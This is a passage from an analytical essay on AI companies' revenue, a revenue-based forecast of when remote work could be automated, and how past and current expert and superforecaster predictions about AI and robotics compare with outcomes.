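This is good evidence that people inside these companies think AI is worth paying for. They had a year to try it, and many pay by usage, so they could have cut back at any time. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because the programmers in METR's first study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and a manager who fears falling behind may keep spending without measuring the results. A few very heavy users could also account for most of the rise in the average.

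Surveys of returns are less encouraging. The consulting firm Bain asked nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called companies' worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. OnlyCFO doubts that most companies spending heavily on Claude have raised revenue or cut costs to match.

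Both kinds of evidence could be right. A company may have spent its first year connecting AI to its systems and training staff, and gained little so far, as happened to factory owners with electric motors in the 1900s. Some benefits, such as a better product, also never appear as savings. But the survey makes it hard to treat Anthropic's revenue as proof that buyers profit.

An office worker who costs $60 an hour costs about $120,000 a year. At their July to September rate, Anthropic's customers were spending as much per year as 565,000 such workers would cost. As a group, they gain only if AI saves or produces more value than they spend on it and on checking its work.

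Their case is also getting easier to make. Anthropic told investors that a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, than with Opus 5, because the newer model has lower prices and is more efficient. OpenAI has cut prices too.

### A forecast from revenue

Price cuts help buyers but slow sellers' revenue growth, which some forecasters use to predict when AI will be able to do most work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He thought revenue was the most reliable trend to extend because no test measures how much of a real job AI can do.

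Erdil first estimated how much revenue full automation would bring. Workers receive about 60% of American output, and Dingel and Neiman estimate that 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home. Wages for those jobs therefore total about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces a quarter of the world's output, so Erdil multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion, then lowered the figure to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind.

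He then projected the sales of the chip maker Nvidia forward until they reached that level. This would take seven or eight years if sales kept growing at the same percentage rate, but centuries if they kept rising by the same number of dollars each quarter, as they had since early 2023. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles. Internet companies are a good precedent for this slowdown, since their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation.

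Erdil said he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years. So far, AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than that. Anthropic and OpenAI together booked about $18 billion in 2025 and $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But growth is slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, and OpenAI's has since stalled.

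The two companies' combined revenue from July to September comes to $108 billion a year, which has to double about seven and a half times to reach $20 trillion. The date depends almost entirely on how the growth slows:

| Growth from now on | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 5.3 months, the latest pace | 3 | around 2030 |
| Doubles every year | 7.5 | 2034 |
| Next doubling takes 5.3 months, and each one after takes 43% longer | 14 | around 2040 |
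| Next doubling takes a year, and each one after takes 43% longer | 32 | around 2058 |

The last two rows use Erdil's rule, because a growth rate that falls by 30% makes each doubling take about 43% longer. The third row would put full automation about five years earlier than his estimate, and the fourth row more than ten years later. Analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to rise from $54.6 billion in 2026 to $126.9 billion in 2027, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site. That would be slightly more than doubling in a year, but OpenAI may well grow more slowly. The record since 2025 is therefore evidence against an immediate slowdown, but it doesn't refute Erdil's date.

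The accounts do weaken one of his supporting arguments. He noted that the industry's annual revenue per chip, measured against a standard Nvidia chip, had stayed at about $10,000 since ChatGPT came out, although AI had improved enormously. He saw no reason for it to rise much until AI had automated most of the economy. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing has since more than quadrupled, even after the fall in the third quarter. This is only one company, and a dollar buys more computing than it used to, but a change that large suggests better models can earn more from the same hardware.

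The $20 trillion figure is probably the weakest part of the forecast. It assumes that AI will earn as much as the workers it replaces, but if several companies sell similar AI, competition could push prices far below wages. At a tenth of the wage bill, AI could do all remote work for $2 trillion a year. The two companies' revenue would reach that level in a little over four years if it doubled annually. Cheap AI would then arrive sooner than Erdil's trend suggests, and the companies that had ordered hundreds of billions of dollars of computing would have much less income to pay for it.

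## Old forecasts whose dates have come

Erdil's date for automating remote work is about 20 years away, so nobody can check it yet. But people have been forecasting capable machines since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Some forecast only capable systems, some also forecast robots, and a few considered the cost, so we can see which obstacles they misjudged.

### Any work within twenty years

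Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, including physical work. People often date the prediction to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Either way, the deadline passed more than forty years ago, and machines still can't do all of that work. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

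Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original passage and found that Simon also expected employers to divide work between people and machines by comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does 100 times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person, but only twice as much digging. As long as machines are scarce, an employer gains most by giving them the bookkeeping and leaving people to dig, even though the machines are better at both. Simon thought people would hold on longest to manual work in rough surroundings, the operation of earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving without a fixed procedure, and face-to-face services.

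Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon left so many jobs to people. This is a weak defence, since people can have a comparative advantage in digging even if machines dig better. Simon's date was wrong, but his list of jobs was more accurate, because AI now drafts legal briefs and writes programs while people still operate excavators and wash the elderly. The main exception is problem solving, where AI has advanced faster than his list implies.

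In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest scientific problems would arrive in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. His cost estimate has held up better than either date. It is roughly $5 billion in today's money, not far above what Anthropic spent on training in 2025, though Anthropic's models can't yet do everything Good had in mind.

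### What 67 computer scientists expected

Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) included a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. As AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes, the article explains little about how the poll was done, and it isn't clear that Michie ran it himself. Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents expected computers to show the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

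The first group's deadline was 1992 and the second's was 2022, so both were wrong. The third and largest group has been right so far. Nearly three quarters of these researchers thought human-level AI would take more than twenty years, contrary to the common story that AI researchers have always said it was twenty years away.

The poll had a separate question about industrial spin-off, which did come well before any human-level AI. By 1986 an expert system called R1, which worked out the parts needed for each computer order, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Expert systems were programs built from rules that engineers had collected from specialists. The chemical company DuPont was using 100 of them by 1988 and saving about $10 million a year. These systems were not human-level AI, but they made economic sense for their buyers forty years ago. Muehlhauser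 thinks the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about products like these.

Michie also warned that human physical skills are harder to build into a machine than they look. Amateur chess players know that grandmaster chess is difficult because they can't play it, but everyone is a grandmaster at moving around and using their hands, so these skills seem easy until someone tries to build a robot that has them. A Stanford robot could already assemble a car's water pump from a gasket, six screws and two main pieces, using mechanical feedback instead of vision, but this was one fixed job in a laboratory. More than fifty years later, the humanoid at Mercedes-Benz was still in a pilot.

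Hurlbert and Poggio (1988), in *Making Machines (and Artificial Intelligence) See*, made a similar point about vision. They thought AI was much closer to systems that could serve as doctors or lawyers than to robots that could replace gardeners or cooks. They gave no date, but the order they predicted looks right.

### A missing theory and a long education

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, forecast AI as a series of steps in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), none of which required a robot body. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in 1 to 50 years and more probably in 2 to 25. Machines that could read English and improve themselves would follow five or ten years later. A few years after that, a machine would come close to human ability in the fields it was designed for, such as mathematics and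 science. His more probable range puts this last step between about 1995 and 2023.

AI now proves open problems in mathematics, so in that field Solomonoff's last step arrived not long after the period he thought most likely. Nobody has completed his first step, a general theory of problem solving. Companies built their models by training very large networks on huge amounts of text. Solomonoff had called the theory the critical bottleneck, although he allowed that something superficially similar to the final machine might be possible without it. Anyone who had multiplied the probabilities of his steps together would have included the chance of finding a theory that turned out to be unnecessary. Christiano warned about this mistake in the estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

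Solomonoff thought that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years, reaching about $10,000 in 2025. Checking this forecast requires an estimate of the brain's computing power. By Cotra's estimate, a single H100 chip from 2023 was enough to match a brain, while by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's it would take between 100,000 and a million of them.

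David Waltz, a computer scientist at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, was more cautious. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) named three obstacles: a science of how thinking works; the engineering of software, sensors and moving parts; and computer hardware. He expected hardware to be the easiest, although the best computers then had about a four-millionth of the brain's power.

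His hardware date comes from two calculations. He considered $20 million affordable because the most expensive supercomputer cost that much. If computing power rose a thousandfold every ten years, $20 million would buy enough processing by 2012. He put the brain's memory capacity at 40 million gigabytes, which would have cost $20 trillion at the time. Memory prices had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate the same amount would cost $20 million in thirty years, around 2017.

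In 2017 that much working memory cost about $320 million, at roughly $8 a gigabyte. The same amount of disk space cost little more than $1 million, and Waltz had predicted that disks would become affordable first. He was too optimistic about working memory by a factor of 16 but right about storage, which is a good result for a thirty-year forecast.

Waltz's forecast was more pessimistic than the summary in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), which has him saying that AI might take another twenty years after 2017. He wrote that understanding the mind and writing the software would take until "well beyond 2017". The machine would then have to be educated, which is what the twenty years were for. Even with the right hardware and structure, it might need as long as a person to reach adult ability, and the first attempt might fail.

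Training a language model takes months, which shows that the education can be much shorter. Waltz expected machines to absorb encyclopedias easily, but he thought deep understanding required sight, touch and the other senses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had a similar worry about slow practice in 2023. All three underestimated how much software could learn from text, though they may still be right about manual work.

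Waltz wrote little about bodies, apart from asking what kind of body a machine would need to understand people rather than pretend to. He didn't say who would buy the machine or compare its estimated cost of $20 million with anyone's wage. Ten years later Moravec made that comparison and concluded that a machine brain had to cost about $1,000. Waltz expected large effects on industry, government and defence, and guessed that the first highly intelligent mobile robots would be in tanks and fighter aircraft. The military funded early work on driverless vehicles through DARPA's races, but the best-known use of the technology is in taxis.

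### Moravec's four generations of robots

In 2008 Moravec set out a schedule for four generations of general-purpose robots in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*. Each generation would have a brain about as powerful as a particular animal's, but he gave dates only for the first and last.

1. Lizard, by 2010. A robot as big as a person would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. This was a miss. In 2026 Brooks could find no laboratory robot that got around ordinary American homes, with their stairs and clutter.
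2. Mouse, no date. The robot would learn on the job, repeating whatever earned a reward and avoiding whatever earned a punishment. This is a partial hit, since developers do train robots with rewards, but mostly before the robots reach a customer.
3. Monkey, no date. The robot would rehearse tasks in a simulation and know what household objects are for. Asked why there were candles on the table, it could explain that its owner likes candlelit dinners. Software can now answer such questions easily, but the robots that would lay the table are slow and clumsy, so this is another partial hit.
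4. Human, by 2040. The robot would reason as well as a person and move about freely. This date hasn't come.

Moravec expected machines to learn chores first and abstract reasoning last, but software learned to prove theorems before any robot could reliably tidy a house.

He believed that suitable bodies already existed and that what robots lacked was computing power. He thought a useful household robot needed only 10,000 MIPS, which he considered about the power of a guppy's brain and a ten-thousandth of a human's. He said he would be proved wrong if there were skills robots still couldn't master once computers were as powerful as the whole human brain. One H100 performs roughly ten times as many operations a second as he thought a human brain did, and robots still haven't mastered housework. A shortage of computing power can't explain that, so the remaining explanations are the software,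 the training data and the hands.

Moravec was more accurate about customers. He recalled industrial robots of the 1980s and 1990s that worked technically but "fizzled commercially". Buyers rejected machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They would forgive a breakdown only if the robot had first run for about six months. A robot that fails in 4% of its attempts falls far short of that standard.

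A durable robot can still fail commercially. Brooks reports that a factory in Oregon recently retired a robot after 35,236 hours of operation, more than twice the working life assumed for the warehouse robot in the break-even example. His former company, Rethink Robotics, made the robot and closed in 2018.

One of Moravec's smaller predictions came true. He expected vacuum cleaners that would map a home, recharge themselves and empty their own dust, and shops now sell them. He also thought they would soon have arms to pick things up, but that has barely begun.

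### Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to mark them every year until 2050. He last marked them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026.

Most of the predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which makes them easy to get right. If Brooks says that robots will help old people wash and get out of bed no earlier than 2028, he is right whether such robots arrive in 2028, in 2060 or never. His record can therefore show that enthusiasts were too hopeful, but it is little help in estimating how long the wait will be.

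Brooks has already marked the 2028 prediction about care robots as correct, because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. He did the same for the prediction about a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house, and both judgments look likely to hold.

Brooks judged a third forecast more hastily. In 2018 he wrote that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. He now considers that forecast settled, because he expected Waymo to end 2026 with ten cities and didn't think it could expand to 50 in a year. But Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas by October, and one area can include several of the 100 biggest cities. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

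His clearest case of too much caution also involves Waymo. He had predicted that a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. By his own account, San Francisco had a service that looked and felt like this eight years sooner. He doesn't count it as a miss, because remote staff advise the cars and Waymo pays people around $20 to do things like closing a door that a passenger left open. That is a reasonable point about the technology, but it matters much less for the economic case because the cars need so little remote help. On the economics, he was about eight years too pessimistic.

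Brooks also gives himself credit for predicting that AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as the next big thing, but admits he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. Giving himself credit is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning.

He thinks he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. For example, he had expected governments to fund research on care robots, and at least one major city to ban human drivers from some of its streets by 2031. But his verdict also covers rockets and electric cars, so it doesn't measure his judgement about AI.

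Car and technology executives did far worse. Brooks has tracked 20 predictions about self-driving cars that they made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those 18 had come true. A few might have counted as true under a less strict definition of "self-driving" than his.

### Which way the errors run

The table also includes two forecasts from the AI Impacts list. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected superhuman AI within thirty years, and in 2007 the AI developer Peter Voss expected human-level AI in under ten.

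| Forecaster | Made in | Obstacle | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 | System and body | Machines can do any human work by 1980 | Too early by at least 46 years |
| Good | 1962 | System | Machine scientist in 1978 | Too early by decades |
| Michie's poll, 27% | 1972 | System | Human-level AI by 1992 | Too early |
| Michie's poll, 32% | 1972 | System | Human-level AI between 1992 and 2022 | Too early |
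| Michie's poll, 42% | 1972 | System | Human-level AI after 2022 | Right so far |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | System | Near-human ability in some fields, probably between 1995 and 2023 | Close, in mathematics |
| Waltz | 1988 | System (hardware) | Memory to match a brain for $20 million by 2017 | Too early for fast memory, right for disks |
| Vinge | 1993 | System | Superhuman AI by 2023 | Too early |
| Voss | 2007 | System | Human-level AI by 2017 | Too early |
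| Moravec | 2008 | System and body | Robots that do simple chores by 2010 | Too early by at least 16 years |
| Executives | By 2017 | System and deployment | 18 predictions about self-driving cars due by 2025 | None met, by Brooks's count |
| Brooks | 2018 | Deployment | Flexible driverless taxis no earlier than 2032 | Too late by 8 years |
| Brooks | 2018 | System and body | Care robots no earlier than 2028 | Right so far |

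Most of the wrong forecasts gave dates that were too early, but that is almost inevitable because this list includes only forecasts whose dates have passed. A 1985 forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2060 can't be wrong yet, so it is left out. If such AI arrives in 2035, every forecast of 2060 will have been too pessimistic, and the list will then include errors in that direction too.

People also remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The quotation is still famous, but Minsky denied at the time saying it, and the same article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". Few people quote Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser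 found that most early AI papers gave no forecast at all, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to publish one.

Later collections have a similar problem. Of the 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. Michie's poll is better evidence about the 1970s because its respondents didn't have to say anything memorable to be included.

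With those limits in mind, whether forecasts were too early or too late seems to depend on the obstacle. Forecasts from the 1960s put thinking machines decades too early. More recently, AI has often progressed faster than expected, as it did with Brooks's forecasts about language models and those made in a 2022 tournament. Forecasts of general-purpose robots, from Simon's to Moravec's, have repeatedly been too early. On deployment, the executives were too optimistic about driverless cars and Brooks was too pessimistic.

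Adding twenty years to every AI forecast because of Simon's mistake would therefore have given poor predictions about software since 2018. Adding time to a robot company's forecast is easier to defend, though the record supporting this is short. The next clear test is Brooks's newer prediction that in 2036 robot hands in real use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands.

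## What panels of experts and forecasters expect

Respondents to Michie's poll in the 1970s had no need to make memorable predictions, and several organisations now run similar polls on a larger scale. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022 and now regularly polls over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. It has also surveyed leading economists.

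Panels of experts and forecasters give dates for capable AI that differ by decades, largely because they were asked about different events. Some questions cover only what AI can do on a computer, while others add physical work, a price, or evidence that people use it.

| Survey | What AI has to do | Physical work included? | Cost limit | Actual use required? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Pass four tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and game-playing | No | None | No | Superforecasters: 50% by 2060 |
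| Tournament follow-up, 2022–23 | Fully substitute for human labour, or change the world as much | Yes | Must be "cheap" | Only for the alternative | Superforecasters: 13% by 2070 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better than people | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better than people | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Drive taxis | Yes | None | Yes | 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 |
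| Expert panel, 2026 | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times human cost | No, but it must be on sale | 80% by 2100 and, if it happens, a median of 2050 |
| Economists, 2025–26 | Add to American output | Yes | None | Yes | Growth of 2.5% a year to 2050 |

Different people answered these questions in different years, so the table can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who answered. Comparing answers from the same group is safer.

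### A tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Only some of the experts worked on AI; the others studied dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. The organisers could not wait until 2060 to award prizes, so on distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other careful forecasters would say, which encourages careful thought but also agreement.

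For the tournament, "advanced AI" meant a single system that could do four things:

- hold a two-hour conversation with judges who were trying to expose it as a machine
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind companies set in job interviews
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in at most 100 hours of play

The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. An AI system could pass all four tests without having a robot body, a low price or a customer.

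The teams disagreed mainly about whether AI would keep improving as developers used more data and computing power. People who gave early dates for AGI thought it would, and also expected wars to set off an AI arms race. People who gave late dates thought this improvement might stop and AI would then need new breakthroughs. They also said the others gave too much weight to recent years. One team's more unusual reason for a late date was that we may live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.

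After discussion, the spread of the superforecasters' predicted dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI specialists who answered grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from one another or because there was a prize for guessing what the others would say.

Forecasters last updated their predictions on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, while the organisers were running a follow-up survey about AI that could replace workers. In that survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance, and experts 25%, that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to substitute fully for human labour, or that AI would have changed the world as much as that would. Superforecasters also gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by then.

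The superforecasters therefore thought that AI could pass the four tests and still be a long way from replacing workers. Someone who gives advanced AI at least a 50% chance by 2070, and cheap replacement of all labour a 13% chance, must think that if advanced AI arrives by then, the chance that cheap replacement has arrived too is at most about one in four. No other survey here comes as close to supporting the argument that large obstacles remain once a capable system exists.

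The 13% is rough because the follow-up had no prizes and no discussion. Hadshar also found contradictions in the answers. Only about 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. As a group, they also gave 15% growth a slightly higher chance by 2070 than by 2100, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

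People find small probabilities especially hard to state. In another of the institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

### AGI without hands, at five times the price

The panel's definition of AGI leaves out robots. It requires a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. The definition allows running costs of up to five times what a person would be paid for the same work.

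According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047.

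It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century has to come off first:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, but this is approximate because it comes from multiplying the median answers to two different questions. The same calculation gives roughly a 27% chance by 2043. That is far above Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%, but their estimate is for AI that can do physical work and costs $25 an hour or less.

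This kind of AGI could exist without being worth paying for, because the definition's cost limit is generous. If a worker costs $60 an hour, the AI qualifies even if it costs $300 for the same work. If its price then halved every year, it would take a little over two years to match the worker's cost, and longer counting the cost of paying someone to check the results. There are also many AI systems that don't meet the definition but are already worth paying for.

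The median also leaves out a great deal of disagreement. Across the panel's surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

Over nine months, the panel raised its estimate of AI's likely effect by 2040. On a ten-point scale where credit cards are a seven, electricity an eight and agriculture a nine, the average rating rose from 7.5 to 7.9 among superforecasters and from 7.9 to 8.1 among experts who answered both times. A rating of eight doesn't imply a quick return, since electricity is also an eight and electric motors took about forty years to supply half of factory power.

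### Taxis, household robots and movers

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the panel's experts expected driverless taxis to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Members of the public expected 12%.

A 20% share of a market of about 55 million rides a week is 11 million rides. Waymo now provides half a million, so the industry would need about 22 times as many, which means doubling roughly every 11 months for four years. Waymo's rides grew faster than that until March 2026, but its published figure hadn't changed by October. Reaching 20% would also take about 88,000 cars, if each carries as many passengers as Waymo's do now. The forecast looks ambitious but possible, and regulators could easily prevent that much growth. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one superforecaster on the panel also expected regulation and physical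 barriers to keep the use of driverless cars well behind what the cars can do.

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*). Unitree's G1 already costs less than that, so the uncertainty is about whether a robot at that price can learn this way. A robot could meet both conditions and still wear out too soon to be cheaper than a worker.

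Professional forecasters disagree about whether robots will take over the work of American labourers and movers. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger says it seems almost inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy and use a lot of energy. Yann Riviere points out that even if robots were good enough, replacing seven million workers would take a lot of them.

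A simple calculation illustrates Riviere's point. If each robot worked 5,000 hours a year at 70% of a person's speed, the job would take about four million robots. At the 2026 rate of about 50,000 a year, factories would need 80 years to make them. If production doubled annually, they would finish in 2032, provided that every robot went to this work and none wore out. Forecasters who agree about what robots will be able to do may therefore still disagree about how soon robots will do these jobs.

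### A share of votes is not a probability

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the panel considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each described what AI and robots could do reliably for no more than a professional's pay, whether or not anyone used them. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

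But the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030, not the probability that each would win. These numbers can be very different. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a dramatic breakthrough, after which everyone would choose "rapid", and expects 15% of the panel to choose it otherwise. On average, she expects about 23% of the votes to go to "rapid", although she thinks it has only a 10% chance of winning.

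Critics raised this problem on an online forum, and the blogger titotal set it out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected both its report and the announcement, which now describe the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The organisers used votes because they wanted to reward accurate forecasts, and no measurement can settle which of three long descriptions fits the world best. The survey is still usable as a rough guide to opinion, but the 23% is unsuitable for calculations that need the probability of rapid progress.

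Another complaint was that even the slow scenario required substantial progress, and panellists had no option for less. The scenario included AI that could handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours, and robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes with occasional help. A comment under titotal's article noted that users of a public forecasting site didn't expect a comparable household robot until mid-2032. A survey co-author replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level.

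Labelling a description "slow" may still have made it seem like the least anyone should expect. Each description also combines software with robots, which is a bigger problem for judging the obstacles, because someone who expected brilliant software and clumsy robots in 2030 would have no good option. In the slow future, AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, but by the summer of 2026 it was already proving open problems in mathematics. Language models controlling a simulated humanoid, however, could barely load a dishwasher that November.

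### Why economists expect capable AI and ordinary growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the most direct survey about the national economy. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In it, 69 economists gave a 47% chance that moderate progress would best describe AI in 2030 and a 14% chance that rapid progress would. Their combined 61% for moderate or rapid progress was almost the same as the AI experts' 62%, so the economists were not especially sceptical about the technology.

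In the moderate scenario, AI runs research laboratories with some human help and completes programming tasks that take a person five days, while robots can find their way around homes and do basic chores. In the rapid scenario, AI performs as well as a very competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

Even so, the economists expected American output to grow by about 2.5% a year to 2050, close to its past rate. They gave several reasons:

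- Work that still needs people would hold back the rest, and past technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity.
- Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build.
- An ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and conflict would cancel some of the gains.
- Money would first go into computing, which would add to output only after productivity improved.

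The last reason is the weakest, because building a data centre counts towards output immediately, except for the imported parts. The argument that people hold back the rest is stronger for the moderate future, where robots can do only basic chores, than for the rapid one.

In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year, which would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. They also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62.6% in 2025, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

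At 3.5% a year, the economy takes 20 years to double. Binder's figure for an economy run by machines was about one year, but that is a physical limit, and investors might never choose to reinvest enough to reach it. Even so, the economists' figure seems too low for a world that has had fast, capable factory robots for twenty years, unless those robots are expensive or restricted. The economists were very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% growth in 2050. At 7%, output doubles in about ten years.

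Their main forecast is also compatible with large profits for AI companies. The $177 billion a year that Anthropic needs before anything is left for investors is less than 1% of American output. A firm could also gain a great deal by using AI to take customers from a competitor, without changing national output.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Oddly, the equivalent date for every occupation is 2116, 69 years later.

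A job is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents were also told to think about whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a juror. The difference of 69 years therefore can't come from the written definitions. It wasn't a one-off either:

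| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Several things could explain the 69-year gap. Before giving a date for every occupation, people gave dates for four: truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Imagining a robot performing surgery may have reminded them how difficult physical work is, whereas "every task" may have made them think of tasks on a computer. If so, much of the gap is the time they expect robot bodies to take. Some people may also have thought about laws and customers despite the instructions, which would add the time they expect deployment to take. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but they would have to expect a lot of disruption for that to explain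 69 years.

AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking some researchers about physical tasks alone, or about occupations without the four examples. Without such a test, 2116 is poor evidence that employers will have to wait until the next century. The date also moved 48 years closer between 2022 and 2023, so researchers didn't have firm views about it.

Respondents may pay little attention to exact definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey with an easier standard, in which machines had to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, and didn't have to be cheaper. The answer was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 that researchers gave in 2016 for every task. Both groups may have answered about a vaguer idea of human-level AI instead. Adding or removing a cost limit may therefore change the answer less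 than it should, while switching from "tasks" to "occupations" changes it a great deal.

The researchers were also more certain about the near future than about the middle of their range. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports that in 2016 they gave a 10% chance that every occupation could be automated within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. By 2023, the 50% date had moved 22 years closer and the 10% date slightly further away.

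### Can a short record support a long forecast?

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked, including those for AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved chances of only 9.3% on MATH and 7.2% on MMLU, while experts had given 21.4% and 25%. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on these tests, and superforecasters did worse than experts despite their better general forecasting record.

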